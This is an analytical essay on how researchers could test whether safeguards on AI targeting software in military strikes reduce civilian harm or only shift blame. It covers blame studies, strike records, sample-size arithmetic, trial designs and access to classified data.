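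Accepting the Pentagon's terms would probably have reduced Anthropic's exposure to lawsuits, since a contract for all lawful purposes lets the military decide how to use the technology. The dispute therefore looks more like a struggle over control than an attempt by either side to escape liability. The rulings concern the designation and don't decide who would be responsible for a wrongful strike. The contested limit on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strikes on Iran, because people approved the targets, although Claude was used with Maven.

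### Whom people blame

Few of these cases reach a jury, but public opinion can influence which officials resign and which companies lose business. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed whichever one it was more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. An officer who approves a wrong target from a computer is in the second situation, because the software erred and the officer failed to correct it. The finding fits Elish's moral crumple zone, and it comes from controlled comparisons rather than case studies like hers.

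People respond differently when the machine makes the fatal choice itself. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave participants in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's case, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. A person who has a chance to intervene may thus attract blame that would otherwise go to the machine, so operators have reason to be wary of a stop button they have no time to use.

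The military chain of command also affects how people assign blame. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz asked participants to judge a human pilot, a drone or an AI that had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow an attack. More than 80% of the participants who were willing to judge machines thought the agent should launch, whether it was human or machine. But they blamed humans and machines differently for their decisions, apparently because they saw only the pilot as part of a hierarchy that could justify the decision.

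Explanations may do little to shift blame in the public's eyes. In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha found that whether an AI system was explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users (*Blaming Humans and Machines*, 2023). The studies did not concern soldiers, however, and a disciplinary board with a log of what an officer read might judge differently from a member of the public reading a short scenario.

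### How much liability there is to move

| Strike | Criminal charges | Discipline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chora, 2007 | None reported | None reported | Damages after the state lost in court |
| Hawija, 2015 | None | None; an inquiry cleared the commander | Community projects; civil case pending |
| Kunduz, 2015 | None | 16 people | $3,000 per injury, $6,000 per death |
| Mosul, 2016 | None reported | None reported | Compensation offered to relatives |
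| Kabul, 2021 | None | None | Condolence payments offered |

These strikes became well known because journalists, lawyers or a large charity pursued them, so they probably make accountability for civilian deaths look more common than it is. Even in these cases, no individual is known to have faced a criminal charge, and no supplier paid compensation. States usually decided whether to pay and how much, and a court decided only in the Chora case.

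The claim that safeguards merely shift liability therefore assumes that more people have been held liable than the record shows. A criminal case against an operator would still fail if the mistake was honest. Safeguards can fairly easily shift the risk of a reprimand or a ruined career, because discipline requires only neglect, and a log showing that strikes were approved in forty seconds is good evidence of it. That risk would fall mainly on operators and middle-ranking officers, unless the log also covers the people who set the pace of approvals.

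Safeguards could also create liability where there was none. If more courts followed the Chora ruling and required states to show why they attacked, a state with poor military records would have to pay for strikes it could not justify. The state is also able to hire translators, slow approvals and replace a faulty database. In the United States, Congress would first have to lift the immunity that keeps such claims out of court, and none of the Senate bills on military AI would do that.

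## Comparisons that could answer the question

None of the evidence so far compares real strikes with and without a safeguard while holding other conditions constant. Most of it also measures only harm or only blame, so it can't show whether a safeguard reduced harm, shifted blame, or did both. Five study designs could each answer part of the question.

| Design | Comparison | Main outcome | Main source of error | Who holds the data |
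|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised exercise | Teams plan simulated strikes with or without a safeguard | Wrong targets approved, simulated civilian deaths | Nobody dies, and the teams know that researchers are watching | Training commands and the research team |
| Replay | Fresh reviewers judge logged recommendations with or without a safeguard | Wrong recommendations accepted | Incomplete logs, and doubt about which targets were wrong | The command, sometimes the software supplier |
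| Staggered introduction | Units that have the safeguard and units still waiting for it | Civilian harm, per strike and in total | Units fight in different places, and staff move between them | Commands, plus monitors on the ground |
| Matched strikes | Similar strikes before and after a rule | Civilian harm per strike | Anything else that changed at the same time | Defence ministries and public incident databases |
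| Comparison between states | Forces with and without the safeguard in one war | Civilian harm per strike | Different targets and different ways of counting | Each ministry, plus monitors |

Exercises and replays are safe but artificial. The other three designs use real strikes, and a war may not have enough of them.

### How many strikes a study needs

Suppose a safeguard lowers the share of strikes that harm civilians from 5% to 4%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, the standard formula for the number of strikes in each group is

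*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

That gives 7.84 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 strikes with the safeguard and 6,700 without it.

The formula treats strikes as independent, but strikes by the same unit share a commander, a district and habits. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) say in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* that the simplest correction is to multiply the result by a "design effect". *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives this as 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of strikes per unit and *ρ* measures how much strikes by the same unit resemble each other. With 50 strikes per unit and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so each group needs about 23,000 strikes by more than 460 units. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess; at 0.01 each group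 would need about 10,000 strikes, and at 0.10 about 40,000.

The Coalition recorded 34,790 strikes in Iraq and Syria, and American forces carried out about 13,500 in Iran. Neither campaign reached the 46,000 strikes the study would need across both groups, even if commanders had split the force in half on the first day. Adding strikes per unit hardly helps, because if outcomes within a unit have a correlation of 0.05, the unit never provides more information than 20 independent strikes would. The study would need at least 335 units per group, however many strikes each carried out. A trial that compared only a few large commands could detect only a very large effect.

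Undercounting makes a reduction in civilian harm even harder to detect. About 1% of Coalition strikes harmed civilians according to official figures, compared with 4.5% according to Airwars' estimate. If a force recognises only one harmful strike in five, a real fall from 5% to 4% appears in its records as a fall from 1% to 0.8%. Detecting that recorded fall takes about 35,000 strikes per group, or 120,000 after correcting for clustering.

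Larger effects take fewer strikes to detect. If the safeguard halved the share of strikes that harm civilians from 5% to 2.5%, about 3,100 strikes per group would be enough, even with clustering. A wartime study that finds "no significant effect" on that share after 2,000 strikes is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. Researchers could also measure something more common than civilian harm, such as approvals of targets based on outdated imagery. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in those approvals would take about 1,000 strikes per group, though researchers would still have to show how many deaths that fall prevents.

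### Exercises with a known answer

Exercises avoid most of this problem because the organisers can choose how many mistakes to plant. If answers are independent, each group needs about 350 wrong recommendations to detect a fall from 40% to 30% in the share that analysts accept. If each analyst sees ten, and the correlation between one analyst's answers is 0.2, each group needs about 100 analysts. Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets at West Point alone.

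Teams could spend several days planning strikes on a simulated town with real targeting software. The organisers would decide at random which teams get source data with each recommendation, which get a working abort procedure, and which keep a full log that a review board will read. The organisers could test the abort procedure by sending simulated civilians into some target areas after launch. Each team should choose how many targets to attack, because the completed experiments fixed that number and could not show whether a safeguard encourages more strikes. The organisers would count all the simulated deaths as well as the wrong approvals.

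The same exercise can test whether blame moves. The organisers would give files on strikes that went wrong to mock boards of inquiry, made up of officers and military lawyers. Some boards would see the full log, and others only the approvals and times. If the full log leads boards to name the commander who set the pace, it moves responsibility towards someone who can prevent the next mistake. If it leads them to name the analyst more often, even though the analyst had only forty seconds, it produces a moral crumple zone. No careers are at stake on a mock board, so its members may be more willing to name senior officers than those on a real one.

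A short exercise can still mislead, because people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with this. It proposes a "double wedge" design, in which some participants always have the assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times.

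Comparing analysts at different stages of using explanations separates effects that a simple trial mixes together. For example, explanations might cut wrong approvals by 10 percentage points when analysts first see them, but habit might add 12 points after three months. Comparing new users with people who have never had explanations would show the 10-point improvement, and comparing long-standing users with new ones would show the 12-point loss. The net effect would be two points more wrong approvals, but a one-day exercise would show only the initial improvement. Testing analysts after they lose the explanations would show whether relying on them has weakened their own judgement.

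Showing explanations for a random half of each analyst's cases would be cheaper, but Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results when users adapt. An analyst who sees explanations half the time forms a weaker habit than one who sees them every time, and may carry that habit over to cases without explanations. Wang and Baiocchi's method also assumes that one participant's tools don't affect another's decisions. Analysts in a targeting cell talk to each other, so the organisers should assign whole cells rather than individual analysts. They also need to keep the software unchanged during the trial.

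The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, a bill that Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced in 2026, could give the Pentagon a reason to run such exercises. According to Just Security, the bill would require the department to determine when AI improves or degrades human performance.

### Replaying real recommendations

In a replay, researchers show new reviewers targets that software nominated in a real war, without the original decision or the outcome. One group might see a database entry as the planners saw it, while another sees the same entry with the date of the imagery and any analyst's notes. The Minab school is too well known to use, but the same database may contain less well-known errors. Because both groups judge the same targets, differences between targets can't distort the comparison. Researchers can also vary the time allowed from forty seconds to ten minutes.

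The log has to include rejected nominations, or the replay will leave out the mistakes that people caught. Wang and Baiocchi recommend "silent" deployment, in which the software records a recommendation even when nobody sees it. Researchers could use those hidden records to see what people decide without the machine.

Finding out which nominations were wrong is the hard part of a replay. Investigators can interview witnesses and examine the site when the force attacked a target, but they may have only later intelligence about rejected targets. If the analysts who made a mistake also supply the "right" answer, the mistake will count as a success in the replay. A replay also can't test deterrence, because reviewers don't expect to be punished for decisions about a past war.

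### Introducing a safeguard in stages

When an army can't train everyone at once, it can draw lots for the order in which units receive a safeguard. Statisticians call this a stepped wedge trial. More units have the safeguard in later weeks, so a ceasefire in those weeks could make the safeguard look effective. In *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) therefore distinguish "vertical" comparisons, between units with and without the safeguard in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, between a unit's results before and after the change. Vertical comparisons keep the benefit of drawing lots, because a ceasefire affects both groups. Once every unit has the safeguard, vertical comparisons are no longer possible.

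In a stepped wedge trial, each unit serves partly as its own control, so the trial sometimes needs fewer units than one with two fixed groups. That saving is unlikely to reduce a requirement of several hundred units to a handful. Staggering the rollout across commands would also mean comparing different wars, since one command may be bombing Iran while another is not attacking anyone. Randomizing the order of the rollout among targeting cells within one campaign would work better.

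*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every combatant command had licences for Maven by early 2026, so it is too late to stagger the rollout of the main American software. An army could still stagger additions to it, such as a display of source dates or a fuller log. A fuller log may reveal deaths that the old one missed, so investigators should visit a random sample of strike sites from both the units that have the addition and those still waiting for it, whether or not anyone has reported harm there.

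### Before and after a rule

The best precedent for a before-and-after study of strikes examined a limit on civilian deaths rather than one of the three safeguards. In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced that drone strikes outside declared war zones required "near certainty" that they would cause no civilian casualties. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, studied strikes in Pakistan and found that the standard had taken effect about two years before the announcement. Civilian deaths averaged 11.9 a month before July 2011 and 1.7 a month afterwards. They estimate from their model that the policy reduced deaths by about 12 a month.

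To rule out other causes, they ran the same analysis on the number of strikes, the number of combatants killed and the weather, and found no sudden change in July 2011. A sudden change in the weather data, for example, would have suggested that the method finds such changes everywhere.

The result is uncertain. The researchers had interviewed officials about the start date, but they also searched the casualty data for a break, which makes finding one at that date more likely. Individual strikes showed no clear break. Under the most cautious estimate of error, the monthly reduction narrowly misses statistical significance. Afghanistan was the only plausible comparison country, and its data were too limited. The United States had also already killed many of the most dangerous leaders in Pakistan, and those who remained may have changed their behaviour. CNA (2014) was less positive about the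 policy, finding that operations in Pakistan and Yemen did not appear to fully meet the goals of mission success and fewer civilian casualties.

Tempo also matters. Strikes fell from an average of 5.2 a month to 3.2. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the drop in strikes alone would have reduced monthly civilian deaths from 11.9 to about 7.3, nearly half of the total decline. The rest came from fewer civilian deaths per strike.

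Researchers could improve on this design by matching each strike after a rule took effect with an earlier one on the same type of target, with a similar weapon, at the same time of day and in an equally crowded place. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how long the planners watched the site.

### Tempo, rules of engagement and the enemy

Targeting software often changes staffing and pace together. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 20-person team using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. Strikes with and without Maven would therefore also differ in staff size and pace. Isolating a safeguard's effect requires comparing strikes with and without that safeguard, using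 the same software and staffing.

The tempo of strikes can be either a rival explanation for differences in civilian harm or part of the safeguard's effect. If an offensive raises the number of strikes in both groups, comparing the groups over the same weeks accounts for this. But if explanations reassure commanders and lead them to attack more often, researchers who statistically control for the number of strikes will exclude the harm they should be measuring.

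Counting harmful strikes per target nomination, instead of per strike, accounts for any change in how many strikes commanders approve. Suppose two groups of commanders each receive 1,000 nominations. Without explanations, commanders approve 600 strikes and 5% harm civilians, which makes 30 harmful strikes. With explanations, they approve 800 and 4% harm civilians, which makes 32. A study that counted per strike would correctly find a lower rate of harm with explanations, even though more strikes harmed civilians.

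Rules of engagement are easier to control for if the log records the number of civilian deaths permitted for each strike, because researchers can then compare strikes under the same limit. In an exercise, they can vary the limit and the safeguard independently, which would also show whether a full log reduces civilian harm more under a strict limit than under a loose one.

Tracking strikes that the safeguard can't affect helps separate its effect from changes in enemy conduct. If the share of harmful strikes falls from 5% to 3.5% where a targeting cell uses the new display, and from 6% to 5% among artillery units that don't use the software, the display accounts for at most half a percentage point of the fall. The rest probably comes from something that affected both, such as the enemy leaving the city. This assumes that the two kinds of strike would otherwise have followed the same trend.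 An enemy may also adapt to the safeguard, for example by jamming weapons that turn back when they lose contact. A short study would miss this response, which is part of the safeguard's long-term effect.

### Comparing states

Several countries bombed Islamic State in the same years, so comparing them holds the enemy roughly constant. But according to the Dutch government, its F-16s used weapons just over 2,100 times. If 5% of one force's strikes harmed civilians, a comparison of two forces that size could reliably detect a lower rate in the other only if it were about 3.3% or less, even if every strike were independent.

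Selection is a more serious problem, because a government with strict rules can decline a risky target that an ally with looser rules then attacks. The first country's record improves even though the strike still kills civilians. A comparison should follow each target until someone attacks it or the Coalition drops it. It should also use one independent count of civilian deaths for every country, since official totals depend partly on how hard each ministry looks for them.

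### Measuring who bears the liability

To find out whether a rule shifts liability, researchers could record who, if anyone, was held responsible for each known incident of civilian harm in the several years before and after the rule takes effect. The list of incidents has to come from outside monitors as well as the military, or it will leave out those for which nobody was held responsible.

| Measure | What to code | What can mislead |
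|---|---|---|
| Who the inquiry names | Role and rank of each person, any supplier, and any fault in the system | Secret or unfinished inquiries |
| Who faces a sanction | Charges, dismissals, reprimands, retraining | Informal damage to careers |
| Who pays | State, supplier or insurer, and the amount | Gifts without an admission of liability |
| Who had control | Time, information and authority of each person named | Logs that begin only at approval |

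The last row tests for a moral crumple zone by checking whether blame shifted to people with less control over the strike. It compares the people named before the rule with those named after it. Two coders should code the cases separately, without knowing which period each case comes from, and report how often they agree.

In a hypothetical case, 100 harmful incidents before a rule lead to sanctions for six operators and four commanders. After the rule, 80 incidents lead to sanctions for 27 operators and three commanders. The rule may have saved lives and also shifted blame towards operators, so a study would need to measure both harm and sanctions to detect both effects.

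Formal sanctions are so rare that statistics may never show whether the rule changed how often they are imposed. If 1% of incidents led to a sanction before the rule and 2% afterwards, detecting the change would take about 2,300 incidents in each period. The Coalition has accepted only 368. Payments are also scarce. Raman and colleagues cite 71 American payments to families in Afghanistan and Iraq in 2019, ranging from $131 to $35,000. Inquiry findings are more promising, because about 90 inquiries in each period would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share that blame an operator.

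### Withholding a safeguard

If a safeguard saves lives, some civilians in the comparison group may die because their attackers didn't have it. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that delaying an intervention to study it requires genuine uncertainty about whether it works. That uncertainty exists for explanations, because they can persuade people to accept wrong targets. There is little uncertainty about the value of being able to call off an attack, so no study should remove a working abort function from a live weapon.

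*Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* argues that promising everyone the intervention eventually doesn't justify delaying it for some people in a staggered trial. Researchers often defend these trials with that promise, and the paper found a version of the argument in 13 of 31 articles. The objection is even stronger in war, where people may be killed before a safeguard is introduced.

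*Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* describes the Ottawa Statement as the usual guide for trials that assign whole groups, but a trial here couldn't rely on consent, because civilians under bombardment can't agree to take part in an experiment on their attackers. The law also limits such a trial, because attackers must take every feasible precaution whichever trial group they are in.

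A wartime trial is easiest to justify when a shortage of trainers or equipment means some units must wait for a safeguard anyway, and a random draw only decides the order. Researchers could also give every unit a safeguard and compare two versions of it, such as a log that a board reviews every week and one that it opens only after a complaint. Either trial would need an outside committee with the power to stop it if one group did clearly worse.

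### Access to classified records

Much of the necessary data is secret, and much of the rest is poorly kept. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that individual units held much of the data they examined, often in slides or their own spreadsheets. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes a US official who had to fly to another country to watch video of a strike after the military replaced the system that stored it. An officer told the researchers that data was missing but could not say how much.

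Governments have given outside researchers access to military records before. For the review Congress ordered, McNerney and colleagues collected strike data and more than 3,000 casualty assessments and other documents. They drew a random sample for closer analysis, which protects against a ministry offering only its best files. The Pentagon paid for the research and reviewed it for secrets before publication. In 2014, CNA had recommended a similar review of counterterrorism operations by an independent team with official sponsorship and full access.

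The Dutch inquiry into Hawija shows the risk of relying on the defence ministry to choose the files. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija received a mission archive that the ministry had filtered. The commission later reopened its work after a video that had supposedly been overwritten turned up. By then it had destroyed the approved records of its interviews, as its own rules required, four weeks after publishing its report. This protected witnesses, and the commission still had its thematic analysis of the interviews, but it could no longer check that analysis against the full records.

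Researchers studying AI safeguards would need a complete index of strikes and target nominations so that they could draw their own sample. They could write their analysis in advance and run it on the military's secure network, so that only totals leave the network. The military could remove details that identify sources or reveal how a weapon responds to jamming, but it should not be able to change the conclusions.

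American law already provides a model for publication. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must take account of credible information from outside groups. If Congress also required it to include the number of strikes, the safeguards in use and the outcome of each inquiry, researchers without a security clearance could begin some of these comparisons.
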